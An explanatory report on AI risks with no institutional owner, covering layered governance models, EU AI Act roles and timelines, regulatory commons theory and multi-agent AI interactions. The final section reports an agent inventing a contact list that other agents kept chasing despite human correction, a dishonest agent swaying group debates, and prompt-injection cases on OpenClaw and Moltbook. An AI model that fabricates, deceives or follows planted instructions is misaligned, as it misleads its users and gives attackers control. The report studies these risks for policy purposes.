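# AI risks with no clear institutional owner

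## The layers of AI governance and what it means to own a risk

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards, company controls and international agreements meant to keep artificial intelligence safe and lawful. Writers on the subject usually call these layers, and each has its own responsible bodies: legislatures and regulators for laws, standards organisations for technical standards, managers and safety staff for company controls, and governments acting together for international agreements. This arrangement suits a risk that falls within one layer. But some risks arise between layers, or between organisations that each look after their own systems. Such a risk has no institutional owner if nobody is responsible for dealing with it, even if everyone concerned knows about it. Financial and environmental regulators faced the same problem long before anyone regulated AI.

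### Models, fine-tunes and agents

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts to fit data. Customers rarely use a model on its own. Companies build it into products such as chat apps or hiring tools, and the model and its surrounding software together make up an AI system. Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as a hospital's discharge letters, so that it does one kind of work better or behaves differently. The resulting model is also called a fine-tune.

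Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. A developer can correct or switch off a model that it keeps on its own servers, but not copies that other people have downloaded. The Centre for Future Generations warns in *Beyond the binary* that others can fine-tune these copies to get round the built-in safeguards.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by planning, using tools and observing the results. A chatbot can describe the flights to Lisbon, while an agent with a browser and a payment card can buy one, find that the hotel is full and change the booking. Since agents act on websites, accounts and programs that belong to other people, their mistakes can affect someone who never chose to use an agent.

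### Dividing governance into layers

Later authors tend to start from the division of AI governance into layers in *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (Gasser and Almeida, 2017). Urs Gasser, a legal scholar, and Virgilio Almeida, a computer scientist, used the internet as their model. Policy debate at the time consisted largely of lists of issues, such as fairness, privacy, autonomous weapons and lost jobs. Gasser and Almeida thought these lists overlooked some structural obstacles. Few people besides the developers understand the systems, societies disagree about what they want from them, and traditional lawmaking copes badly with so much uncertainty.

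They proposed modularity, the engineer's practice of splitting a complicated system into parts so that fewer interdependencies need analysis. Layering is one form of it, familiar from the reference models that network engineers have used since the late 1970s. Their own model has three layers between society and AI applications:

- The technical layer, at the bottom, consists of algorithms and data, together with principles for handling them, such as auditability and rules against discriminatory use of data.
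- The ethical layer holds principles that apply to every kind of AI application, many of them drawn from human rights. An insurer whose software charges a group more because of its members' age or gender would breach one of these, the principle of equal treatment.
- The social and legal layer is where societies create institutions and allocate responsibility for regulating AI. Gasser and Almeida cite a proposal by the legal scholar Matthew Scherer for a public body that would define AI, exempt some research settings from strict liability and set up a certification process.

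They expected the layers to develop at different speeds, with standards and principles coming first and national legislation later. They claimed only that the model could be a "helpful heuristic" for seeing how norms and laws might work together.

The analogy with network engineering is limited. A network's layers work together because engineers specify exactly what each layer passes to the next. The handovers between a parliament, a standards committee and a company's safety team are much less precisely defined, so treating these bodies as modules means ignoring interdependencies before they are safe to ignore. Gasser and Almeida also describe layered governance as a responsibility that all the relevant actors share, which leaves open who has to act first when a problem falls between two layers.

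Authors also disagree about where the layers lie. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) reviews several schemes, each of which uses a different criterion. Gasser and Almeida separate kinds of requirement. Ben Shneiderman separates the places where people can act: the team, the organisation and the industry. Another group goes by how far ahead managers plan. The paper adds an "hourglass", tested with a large Finnish financial company, in which legal and social demands pass from the environment through the organisation to each AI system, and information about the systems passes back up. A recent essay in Lawfare instead sorts the technology, putting models and protocols in a "logical" layer and the applications people use in a "social" one.

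A risk can therefore fall inside a layer on one map and on a boundary between layers on another. The hourglass, for example, shows one organisation and its surroundings, so it leaves out problems that two organisations' systems cause each other. The choice of map can't settle whether a risk lacks an owner, because that depends on the institutions themselves.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, address that question more directly, because they assign an owner to every layer. Avinash Agarwal works in India's Department of Telecommunications and Manisha Nene at its Defence Institute of Advanced Technology. Their practical objection to existing rules is that a law may require AI systems to be fair without specifying how to measure fairness. Their framework traces a single requirement from the law down to a certificate.

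| Layer in Agarwal and Nene's framework | Primary owner |
|---|---|
| 1. Laws, regulations and policies | Governments, multilateral organisations |
| 2. Standards | Standards organisations |
| 3. Standardised assessment procedures | Standards organisations |
| 4. Standardised assessment tools and metrics | Academia, researchers, industry |
| 5. Certification ecosystem | Developers, auditors |

Agarwal and Nene's framework is useful for finding gaps in the reporting of AI incidents, meaning failures and harms that should be recorded. In law, they found some reporting duties for high-risk systems in the European Union but no universal structure for the reports. Among standards, they found no agreed definition of an incident, so the two best-known public databases count different things. They also found no common method for judging how severe an incident is, and the databases depend on manual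 entry. Anyone who wanted to improve incident reporting could work through these gaps and would know whom to approach about each one. The framework also helps with fairness, which has had far more attention. India already has a government fairness standard, though it covers only tabular data and one family of learning methods, and the state is paying for a matching test tool that might never be profitable.

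Layers are good for finding what is missing along a known line of work and for telling specialists which part is theirs. But the table lists no owner for what passes from one row to the next. Agarwal and Nene fault earlier layered models for saying too little about coordination across layers. They respond by describing how each layer builds on the one before when the system works, but they don't give anyone the task of repairing it when it breaks. Some of the owners are also very broad, such as "Academia, researchers, industry", a group for which nobody can set a deadline.

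A delay in Europe shows how a problem in one layer can affect another. In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the standards that companies would use to comply with the high-risk rules of the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. CEN and CENELEC did not finish the work by the August 2025 deadline. The rules were to apply a year later, and the Commission concluded that the lack of standards put that start in jeopardy. It proposed to tie the new start date to the readiness of the standards. The legislators instead chose fixed dates, which will hold whether or not the standards are ready, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). Late standards in the second layer had delayed the rules in the first by sixteen months. Still, the Commission could see the delay and propose a remedy, and the European Parliament and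 the Council could change the law.

### Duty, information and power

A body owns a risk if it has the duty to deal with the risk, the information to detect it and the power to act on it.

Duty means a legal or otherwise binding obligation that covers this risk, not just a neighbouring one. Information means the body can see the risk in time, either directly or by making others report it. Power means the body can change what happens, for instance by ordering a repair, stopping a product or imposing a fine. Several bodies may hold the three between them, which is enough if their arrangement works in practice. An orphaned risk is a recognisable risk for which no single body or such arrangement has all three.

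Two neighbouring towns might each time their traffic lights sensibly for their own streets, but together leave cars queued across a railway crossing on their boundary every evening. The railway's drivers see the cars, but the railway can't change the lights. Either town could change its own lights, but neither has a duty beyond its boundary or a copy of the other's timing plan. No one owns the risk to the people in the cars. The risk would have an owner if the towns and the railway met regularly and had settled who changes what, but a committee that could only exchange views would not be enough.

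An unowned risk is different from ordinary neglect, though the two are easy to confuse. A landlord who knows that a stair rail is loose and doesn't fix it still owns the risk, because the landlord has the duty, the information and the power to act. The tenants need a way to make the landlord do so, such as a complaint to the council or a court order.

A shortage of enforcers is a different problem. Suppose a city has two food inspectors and three thousand restaurants. The law clearly assigns responsibility for food safety, and the inspectors can close a dirty kitchen, but they can't visit enough kitchens to know which are dirty. Hiring more inspectors would help without changing anyone's duties, whereas hiring more traffic engineers in either of the two towns would not get the cars off the crossing.

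Finally, people may dispute who is to blame for a harm. When two drivers collide at a junction and each accuses the other, the insurers, and if need be a court, have the job of deciding who was at fault. They can obtain the evidence and make someone pay. Blame concerns a harm that has already happened, whereas ownership concerns who should have been preventing it and who will prevent the next one. People can still argue about compensation when a risk has a clear owner, and a court can award damages for a harm that no institution had the job of preventing.

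Real cases will not always fit these categories neatly. An inspectorate can be so short of staff for so long that it owns a risk only on paper. Two parties who each deny responsibility for a risk may both be right, in which case the risk is an orphan. One way to sort such cases is to imagine that every body does its present job fully and with enough staff. If the danger would remain, as it would at the railway crossing, the risk is an orphan; otherwise, the problem is neglect or a lack of resources.

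### The EU AI Act

The 2024 EU AI Act is the most elaborate attempt so far to give AI risks owners by law. According to the European Commission, the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans a few practices outright, including social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for loans, must meet strict requirements on data quality, logging, documentation and human oversight. The main duty for chatbots and deepfakes is disclosure. The large majority of AI systems in use in the EU, such as spam filters, face no new rules.

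The duties depend on roles, whose legal definitions are on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A company that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses it to hire staff is a deployer. A person who runs an AI agent at home to manage a private diary is neither.

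It can be unclear who holds these roles. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that when a client outsources development, it is uncertain how much control the client must have to count as the provider. This case is closer to the two drivers than to the railway crossing, since one of two identifiable companies has the duty. The role can also pass to another company. Paul, Weiss point out that a business that fine-tunes a general-purpose model for a high-risk use, and so gives it a new purpose, may become the provider of a high-risk system. A separate threshold determines when a fine-tuned model counts as a new general-purpose model.

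The AI Act has a separate chapter of obligations for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models of significant generality that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The definition excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which include cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the models, so each provider starts by assessing the risks from its own models.

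Supervision falls mainly to the AI Office, a part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models and some AI systems, and to national authorities, which oversee most other systems. The AI Office is a good example of a risk owner. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law commonly known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives it authority over AI systems. Where one company has developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office has, with some exceptions, the exclusive duty to enforce the Act against that company. To get information, it can demand documents and access to the system, order the company to keep its data, and enter and search business premises. If the system is high-risk, the company must also report serious incidents to it. The AI Office also has the power to order changes,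 impose fines, take a system off the market, and add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply.

All of this concerns whether a particular operator has complied with the Act. If two systems cause harm together while each complies, the AI Office may have nothing to enforce.

An authority that owns a risk on paper also needs the staff to manage it. The Commission has acknowledged that enforcement will depend on member states properly designating their national authorities and giving them adequate resources, and the preamble to the Digital Omnibus concedes that the national arrangements were late. As in the example of the two food inspectors, the problem would go away if the authorities were in place and fully staffed. The Act already requires each state to name an authority, so a state that fails to do so is neglecting an existing duty.

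Agents fit less easily into the scheme. In guidance issued before most of the Act applied, the European Commission described its thinking on how to regulate them as preliminary. The Digital Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, under emerging technologies that no other code covers. Draft guidelines on high-risk systems go further. As Paul, Weiss summarise them, regulators will assess an agentic system as a whole, so a provider cannot escape the high-risk rules just because each component looks harmless by itself. The provider therefore owns the risk of the combined system, at least where one company supplies all of it.

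The Act has come into application in stages, and the Digital Omnibus moved the later ones.

| Date | What applies under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on prohibited practices; duties on staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for providers of general-purpose models; governance rules |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency; enforcement by the AI Office and national authorities begins |
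| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive uses, such as employment, education and border control |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys |

The postponement matters most for the information available to authorities. Until December 2027, an authority investigating a hiring tool cannot count on finding the logs and technical documentation that the high-risk rules will require. After that, the rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

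## How dividing up governance leaves risks without an owner

Governments split regulatory work among agencies partly because specialists do it better and partly because of politics. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, describes one way politics divides the work. An interest group persuades legislators to give a task to an agency it favours, and years later a different group wins a related task for another agency. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, see the resulting division of authority in virtually every field of American regulation and expect it to last. They open with President Obama's complaint that the Interior Department was in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water.

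The salmon have an owner in each place, so dividing up governance is not enough to leave a risk without an owner. Four additional mechanisms, alone or together, can leave a risk unowned, but each depends on premises that may be false in a given case.

### Checking parts one by one

Regulators usually assess one product or one company at a time. Even careful regulators will miss a danger that depends on how products or companies interact if each one passes its own check and nobody has the job of checking the combination.

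In *Something from "nothing"*, the toxicologists Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) tested eight chemicals that imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, which is used in plastics, and genistein, which occurs in soya. They used yeast cells engineered to give a measurable signal when a chemical activates the oestrogen receptor. They first measured how the signal rose with the dose of each chemical alone, which gave them two benchmarks per chemical. The no-observed-effect concentration (NOEC) is the highest tested concentration whose effect is statistically indistinguishable from no treatment. The EC1 is the concentration that produces 1% of the maximum effect, according to a curve fitted to the data. They then mixed all eight chemicals in proportion to their potency, so that none would dominate, and the mixture had a substantial effect even though each chemical was well below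 both its NOEC and its EC1.

In one test each chemical was at half its EC1, according to Kortenkamp, in *Endocrine Disruption*, a talk about these experiments. All eight act on the same receptor, so a dose of one can stand in for a dose of another. Toxicologists call this model concentration addition. It predicts that a mixture will produce 1% of the maximum effect when

c₁/E₁ + c₂/E₂ + … + c₈/E₈ = 1

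where c is the concentration of each chemical in the mixture and E is its EC1. Eight halves make 4, so the yeast received four times the dose needed for a 1% effect. At low doses the effect can also rise faster than the dose. On a standard curve at the steep end of the range that Kortenkamp gives, each chemical alone would produce about 0.25% of the maximum. Eight such effects add up to 2%, but the combined dose would produce about 14%. The measured effect agreed closely with concentration addition, and simply adding up the separate effects gave far too low a figure. With every chemical at half its NOEC, the mixture produced up to 40% of the maximum effect.

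Kortenkamp stressed that the effect was additive and did not require the chemicals to strengthen one another. He thought his field had spent too much effort looking for such synergy. The effects of chemicals that work by unrelated routes can add up too. If 100 of them each produce 1% of the maximum effect independently, the joint effect is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

Yeast cells lack the hormonal feedback of a human body. Kortenkamp agreed with a questioner that nobody could apply the result to animals without repeating the experiments. Later work on minnows did find that five such chemicals had a joint effect at concentrations where none had a detectable effect alone.

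To keep the sum below 1, a regulator has to divide a permitted total among all the chemicals present, and an official who assesses one chemical cannot do that without knowing about the others. Kortenkamp admitted that nobody knew how many relevant chemicals there were. But this gap can be avoided. Another member of his audience, Jim Lamb, described work in the United States on assessing the joint risk from pesticides that act on the body in the same way. Once somebody has the task of adding up the doses, the third premise no longer holds and the risk may have an owner.

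### What definitions leave out

Every rule needs a definition or a threshold, so every rule leaves something out. Usually the exclusion is deliberate, as with spam filters under the EU AI Act. What a rule leaves out becomes a risk without an owner only if it is still dangerous and no other rule covers it.

Rule-makers often set thresholds where measurement is easy. One example is the no observed effect concentration (NOEC), below which an experiment detected no effect, though there may still have been one. Kortenkamp compared the NOEC of one form of the pesticide DDT, from a test on human cells, with the curve fitted to the same data. At that concentration, the effect was 9% of the maximum according to the curve. NOECs also tend to be higher when researchers test fewer concentrations or use a more variable test, so a poorer study can produce a more permissive limit.

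Companies can design products to fall just outside a rule's definition, and the definition can become outdated as technology changes. For example, a rule for AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power will not cover a later model that reaches the same ability with less than that.

Officials also decide how to read a definition, and they sometimes read it narrowly. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) insisted that it had no authority over greenhouse gases until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2007. The Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it had authority over tobacco. It later claimed that authority, but the Court held in 2000 that it had none, and Congress did not grant it until 2009. Hardly anyone in those years doubted that smoking was dangerous. Gersen suggests that agencies may sometimes prefer autonomy to wider jurisdiction,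 which would explain why they turn work away.

### The regulatory commons

A risk can also go unattended because too many bodies could deal with it. William Buzbee, an American legal scholar, named this problem the "regulatory commons" in 2003. He adapted the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture each add animals until the grass is gone. Buzbee looked at the officials who might have protected the pasture, whereas most writers concentrate on the pasture and the herders. These officials share the opportunity to regulate, and each has reason to leave it unused.

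His argument applies only when several regulators could have authority over a harm, none of them leads, and their territories poorly match its causes and effects. People who want something done do not know whom to ask, so they spread their complaints across several offices, and each office sees only modest demand. Acting takes effort and carries political risk, yet it earns an official little credit, and another regulator's decisions may undo the work. Officials are also unlikely to be blamed for doing nothing, since the others could equally well have acted and did not.

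To illustrate the incentives, suppose pollution does 12 units of damage a year, 4 in each of three regulators' territories. Any one regulator can end all of it at a cost to itself of 6 units, and each cares only about its own territory and costs.

| One regulator's choice | Neither of the others acts | At least one other acts |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 4 − 6 = −2 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Wait | 0 | 4 |

Each regulator does better by waiting in both columns, so all three wait, even though action would prevent 12 units of damage at a cost of 6. If they agreed to split the cost equally, each would gain 2. A single regulator responsible for all three territories would gain 6 by acting, so it would act.

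If the cost falls to 3, acting is worth 1 to a regulator even if nobody helps, so a regulator that knew it was alone would act. With three regulators, each would still rather have another do it. If they can't agree on who goes first and each acts with the same probability, that probability settles where acting and waiting have the same expected value: 1 = 4(1 − q²), where q is the chance that a given regulator waits. This makes q about 0.87, so all three wait 65% of the time. With only two regulators, both wait 56% of the time, so adding a third makes it more likely that nobody acts.

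The threat of blame can make a regulator willing to act alone. Suppose a disaster brings the pollution into the news, and each regulator will now lose 3 in reputation if nobody acts. At the original cost of 6, a regulator that acts alone still loses 2, but that is better than losing 3. Buzbee therefore expected long periods of neglect, interrupted by occasional and sometimes strict regulation after a crisis. He thought this could explain why the same political system over-regulates some things and ignores others, whereas legal scholars had mostly worried about over-regulation.

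### Overlap and underlap

Some disagree that shared authority leads to waiting. Gersen separates two choices a legislature makes when it assigns authority: whether to give it to one agency or several, and whether to cover the whole field or only part of it. Two agencies with authority over the same matter have overlapping jurisdiction. If neither has authority over it, the gap is called underlap, which scholars have studied much less. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because a statute vague enough to give two agencies authority may turn out to give it to neither.

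Overlap has advantages. A second agency may catch what the first one missed, as airbags back up seat belts, and capturing two regulators costs an industry more than capturing one. But agencies, unlike airbags, can react to each other. Gersen reports a model by the political scientist Michael Ting in which a second agency helps when both agencies' aims are far from the legislature's. When their aims are close to the legislature's, each relies on the other to do the work and the results get worse, so in this model even well-meaning regulators can create a regulatory commons problem.

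Gersen also argues that a legislature might leave the boundary between agencies vague on purpose, so that they compete to build expertise and claim the territory. Buzbee expects nearly the opposite from the same arrangement. Which outcome is more likely depends on whether agencies want more territory. Gersen describes the evidence as mixed, since some officials try to expand their territory while others avoid subjects that are controversial or likely to bring them into conflict with another agency. Agencies seem more likely to compete over a new subject if it brings budget and prestige, and to wait if it mainly brings complaints. Many AI risks could prompt either response, depending on how popular the subject is at the time.

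Overlap causes problems even when agencies do compete. They may duplicate inspections, interpret the same statute differently, or rush to be first in court so that their own reading prevails. The public may not know which of them to blame. Anyone who tries to close a gap by giving one more body a share of the responsibility should consider these problems, along with the risk that all the bodies will wait for one another to act.

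### Information in one place and power in another

When one body has information about a risk and another has the power to act, the first has to pass the information to the second. It may not do so if it has no duty to, if secrecy rules forbid it, or if its staff don't recognise the information's significance. The second body can't always ask for the information, because it may not know it exists.

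Freeman and Rossi call authority fragmented when different agencies have the powers to deal with different aspects of one larger problem. They cite three examples of poor coordination that drew wide criticism: the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the responses to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill in 2010. The official commission of inquiry into the 2001 attacks found that the CIA had learned by early 2000 that one future hijacker held an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. The watchlist that border officers used did not include their names until August 2001.

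The CIA's failure to pass on the names is strong evidence that separating information from the power to act on it can be disastrous, but weaker evidence of an orphaned risk. The CIA was supposed to share such names, and the other agencies could have acted if it had, so the failure is closer to neglect. The risk would have been orphaned if the CIA had done its whole job and still had no reason to tell anyone.

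Courts can also create such a split when they try to make responsibility clear. In 1979 a federal appeals court ruled that the Interior Department, not the EPA, had sole authority over air quality on offshore oil rigs. Rig operators then knew whom to obey and avoided conflicting orders. But the EPA, which had the government's main experts on air pollution, had no authority there, and Interior had to obtain or build up the expertise. Gersen observes that American courts often look for a single responsible agency in this way.

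### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson opposed automatically blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. He wanted to judge individuals by what they had contributed and what they could have known, and he was sceptical of excuses such as "somebody else would have done it anyway".

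The "problem of many hands" concerns blame after the event, so it can arise even where a risk has a clear owner. For example, investigators may never settle how to divide the blame for an air crash among the fifty people who contributed to it, even though an aviation authority had the job of keeping the aircraft safe.

Blame still affects prevention, because officials who expect to share it with many others have less to fear from inaction. In the example of the three regulators, if sharing the blame reduces the loss for waiting from 3 to 1, waiting becomes the better choice again.

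### Deliberate gaps and general law

Legislators leave some gaps on purpose. Regulation costs money and can suppress useful things, so a legislature may examine a small risk and reasonably decide to leave it alone. That risk is not an orphan merely because no agency is assigned to it. But deliberate gaps are not always well considered. Gersen lists avoiding blame among the aims legislators may have when they design agencies, and a vague statute serves that aim well. It helps to ask whether anyone examined the risk before leaving it out, and whether anyone has to look again if it grows.

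A legislature can pass a law on any risk, but that power does not make it the owner of every risk. It has no standing duty to watch a particular risk and often cannot detect it, and a new law may take years.

General law is a more serious objection. Negligence, fraud and price-fixing are unlawful whether or not somebody uses AI to commit them. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, is not limited to particular technologies. It also gives companies that expect to pay for damage a reason to prevent it. Competition authorities can investigate, demand documents and impose fines, so they may fully own a risk that no AI statute mentions.

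How well general law fills a gap depends on how the gap arose. It works best when a technical definition leaves something out, because a court can decide whether a company behaved reasonably without first deciding whether its product was "high-risk". Interaction risks are harder, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to show that a particular defendant was careless and caused the harm. If eight companies each release a reasonable amount of a chemical and the total is harmful, there may be no careless defendant. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the injured person must still connect the harm to its sources. Criminal law generally requires a guilty person. Competition law usually requires an agreement or the abuse of a dominant position, so it may not cover two pricing programs that each learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their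 owners.

Courts also depend on someone bringing a case, and people who do not know what caused their illness cannot bring one. A court that acts after the harm can compensate the victims of a small accident much better than those of a very large one. An account of each risk therefore has to consider general law as a possible owner, but the existence of general law does not prove that the risk has one.

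### What to look for in a case

If these mechanisms are real, they should leave different traces in the history of a failure.

| Mechanism | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking parts one by one | Each part passed a sound check, and the harm came from the combination | One part was defective, and an ordinary check would have caught it |
| What definitions leave out | The source of the harm lay outside the relevant definition or threshold, perhaps by design | A rule covered it, but nobody enforced the rule |
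| The regulatory commons | Several bodies could have acted, all of them waited, and action followed a public crisis | Bodies competed for the task, or only one could have acted |
| Information separated from power | Someone could see the danger in time, but the body able to act learned of it late or never | The body with the power knew and did nothing |

Statements made after a disaster are poor evidence for any of the four, and especially for the regulatory commons, because almost every organisation then denies that it was responsible, whether or not it was. Records from before the event are more reliable evidence of who had legal authority, what they knew, and whether anyone had asked them to act.

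## AI agents from different organisations interacting

An AI agent can pass every test its owner sets and still do harm when it deals with other companies' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) identifies who is in a position to act on each way that interacting agents can fail, including the cases where nobody is. Researchers at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the report for the Australian government. They leave the law and policy recommendations to others.

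Consultations in mid-2026 with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups showed that companies still rarely connect their agents to other companies' agents on purpose. Most business agents either help staff with work that a person or a program then checks, or do narrow jobs for customers, such as turning claim documents into structured data. Agents from different organisations tend to meet without such planning. For example, a customer may send a personal agent to a help desk built for people, and the company may never find out. Companies are also starting to set up interactions with outside agents deliberately. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders of two banks authorise an agent to buy things for them.

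The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), which commissioned the work, acknowledges in a web summary with the same title that none of the failures is entirely new. People also misunderstand each other, pass on errors and fix prices, but agents do so faster and on a larger scale, which leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake before it grows.

### Who controls the whole system

Reid and colleagues classify deployments by how much governance their agents share. In the simplest setting, which they call singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. An insurer might have one agent that sorts claims and another that assesses them. Faults in how the two interact may take many rounds to appear, so the insurer has to test them together. It can do so in a closed copy of its working environment. It can also log what each agent passes to the next, and shut down a supervising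 agent along with any agents it has started.

Agents can interact badly even when someone has control over them. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 one of them, running OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the rest took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them it didn't exist. Each had wasted more than eight hours by the time a person ended the search, which was possible because one operator ran the whole environment. The operator eventually banned o3.

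Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. Two national regulators and two air traffic control systems handle such flights routinely because they follow a framework from the International Civil Aviation Organization. An online marketplace could provide a similar framework for agents that buy and sell, through terms that would bind the traders and software that would carry their messages.

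Members cannot inspect each other's agents, so ordinary mistakes can go unnoticed. In one of the report's examples, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share an electronic order for coffee, with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer expects 18 bags on 7 March, while the supplier prepares 18 crates for 3 July. Each company's own log shows a correct order. Testing the agents together might reveal the problem in advance, but somebody has to organise the test and the members have to take part. The marketplace is best placed to watch all the trading, and it can suspend an agent, though only on its own platform. It may also have little reason to look for some problems, such as those that raise prices, if it charges sellers a percentage commission and so earns more when prices rise.

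On the public internet, agents from different organisations interact under no common authority. An organisation can limit what its own agent can do and treat every unfamiliar agent as hostile, or it can deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. Either policy may protect the organisation's agent, but neither gives the organisation control over other agents.

| Setting | Who can evaluate the whole | Who can monitor the whole | Who can stop the whole |
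|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs all agents | That organisation, by testing the agents together | That organisation, if its reviewers can keep up | That organisation |
| Several organisations share rules | The members jointly, if they agree to common tests | The platform operator, if members share their data | The operator, on its own platform only |
| Open environment | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody; each organisation can stop only its own agents |

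Some of Reid and colleagues' examples suggest that outsiders can bring an organisation into one of these settings, although the researchers say that it enters through its own deployment decisions. A help desk leaves the first row of the table as soon as a customer uses an agent to contact it. The security firm Zenity Labs also showed that hidden instructions could make an agent running on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, open a new chat channel to an attacker's bot. In both cases the company might still believe that it controlled the whole system.

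### Tasks that nobody has taken on

Anyone dealing with an unfamiliar agent needs to know whose it is. Technical standards for digital credentials exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues them to agents. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt largely solved it with a free, automated service that issues the certificates browsers use to check a site. A commercial agent platform can issue credentials to its own agents but has no reason to do so for anyone else's, and people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer. Withdrawing a credential is also hard, because no central provider stays in touch with everyone who might rely on it. Reid and colleagues think a government-funded standards body might suit the task, and report that "none has taken it on".

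According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers found over 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but could establish only around 17,000 human principals, the people on whose authority the agents act. That is about 88 agents per person. A person may openly run many agents, so the count doesn't prove deception, but it suggests that the number of agents vouching for a seller is a poor measure of trust. If a buyer's agent finds eighty good reviews of a seller, all eighty may come from the seller. Security specialists call this a Sybil attack.

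No one is responsible for stopping a failure that spreads across agent platforms. If someone slips harmful instructions into a popular tool in a public registry, agents at dozens of companies could pass them on. The registry can withdraw the tool and each company can switch off its own agents, but the instructions may already be circulating through marketplaces and other registries. Stock exchanges have automatic trading halts, and computer security teams have established ways of responding to incidents together, but no standards body has brought agent platform operators together to arrange anything similar. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted activity across platforms and other businesses lost money. The incentives resemble those in Buzbee's regulatory commons, because the operator that acts bears the cost and the legal risk while everyone shares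 the benefit.

A third task is to monitor the agent population as a whole, for example to notice when a small group of agents is gaining unusual influence. A marketplace operator can see which sellers' agents move their prices together, because the transactions pass through its software. On the open internet, no platform sits between the agents, so nobody has a comparable view. Researchers have suggested that organisations could voluntarily pool their data, or that statistical methods could work from partial data. These methods are at an early stage, and it is not settled what kind of institution would use them.

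Even if every existing body had enough staff and did its present job, nobody would do these three tasks, so the risks behind them look at least partly orphaned. General law covers some of the conduct. In many countries it is a crime to plant instructions that make another company's agent hand over its passwords, and the police have a duty to investigate. But the lack of trusted identities makes it harder for existing authorities to do this work, because they will struggle to find the culprit if they can't connect an account to a person.

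### What experiments have found

The harm these gaps allow is harder to estimate because most of the evidence on groups of language-model agents comes from simulations. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random within groups of 24 to 200. Both agents in a pair chose a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from the same list. They gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds, and its instructions did not mention a larger group.

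The groups nevertheless settled on a single name without central coordination. They also favoured some names over others, even where agents on their own had shown no preference. Testing each agent separately would not have revealed this bias. A committed minority could then overturn the established choice once it was large enough. However, the names were just letters, with nothing at stake in which one a group chose, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. The experiment shows that a group can have a bias its members lack, but not how often this will happen in hiring or lending.

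Other simulations produced results closer to a recognisable harm. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues (2024) gave groups of agents a shared resource that renews itself if nobody takes too much, such as a stock of fish. Most groups with neutral instructions soon used it up. Even the most successful model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia and colleagues (2026) added one persuasive and dishonest agent to a group debate. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points, and more than 30% of its members moved towards a false answer.

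Using several companies' models may offer less protection against shared errors than one would hope. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, evaluated over 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, as Reid and colleagues report. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Agents from companies that select their models independently could therefore still make the same mistake.

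Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. In a risk assessment of Moltbook, Riegler and Gautam (2026) documented 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in posts. One account or person was responsible for 60 duplicate posts. The figure of 506 doesn't measure how many agents followed the instructions.

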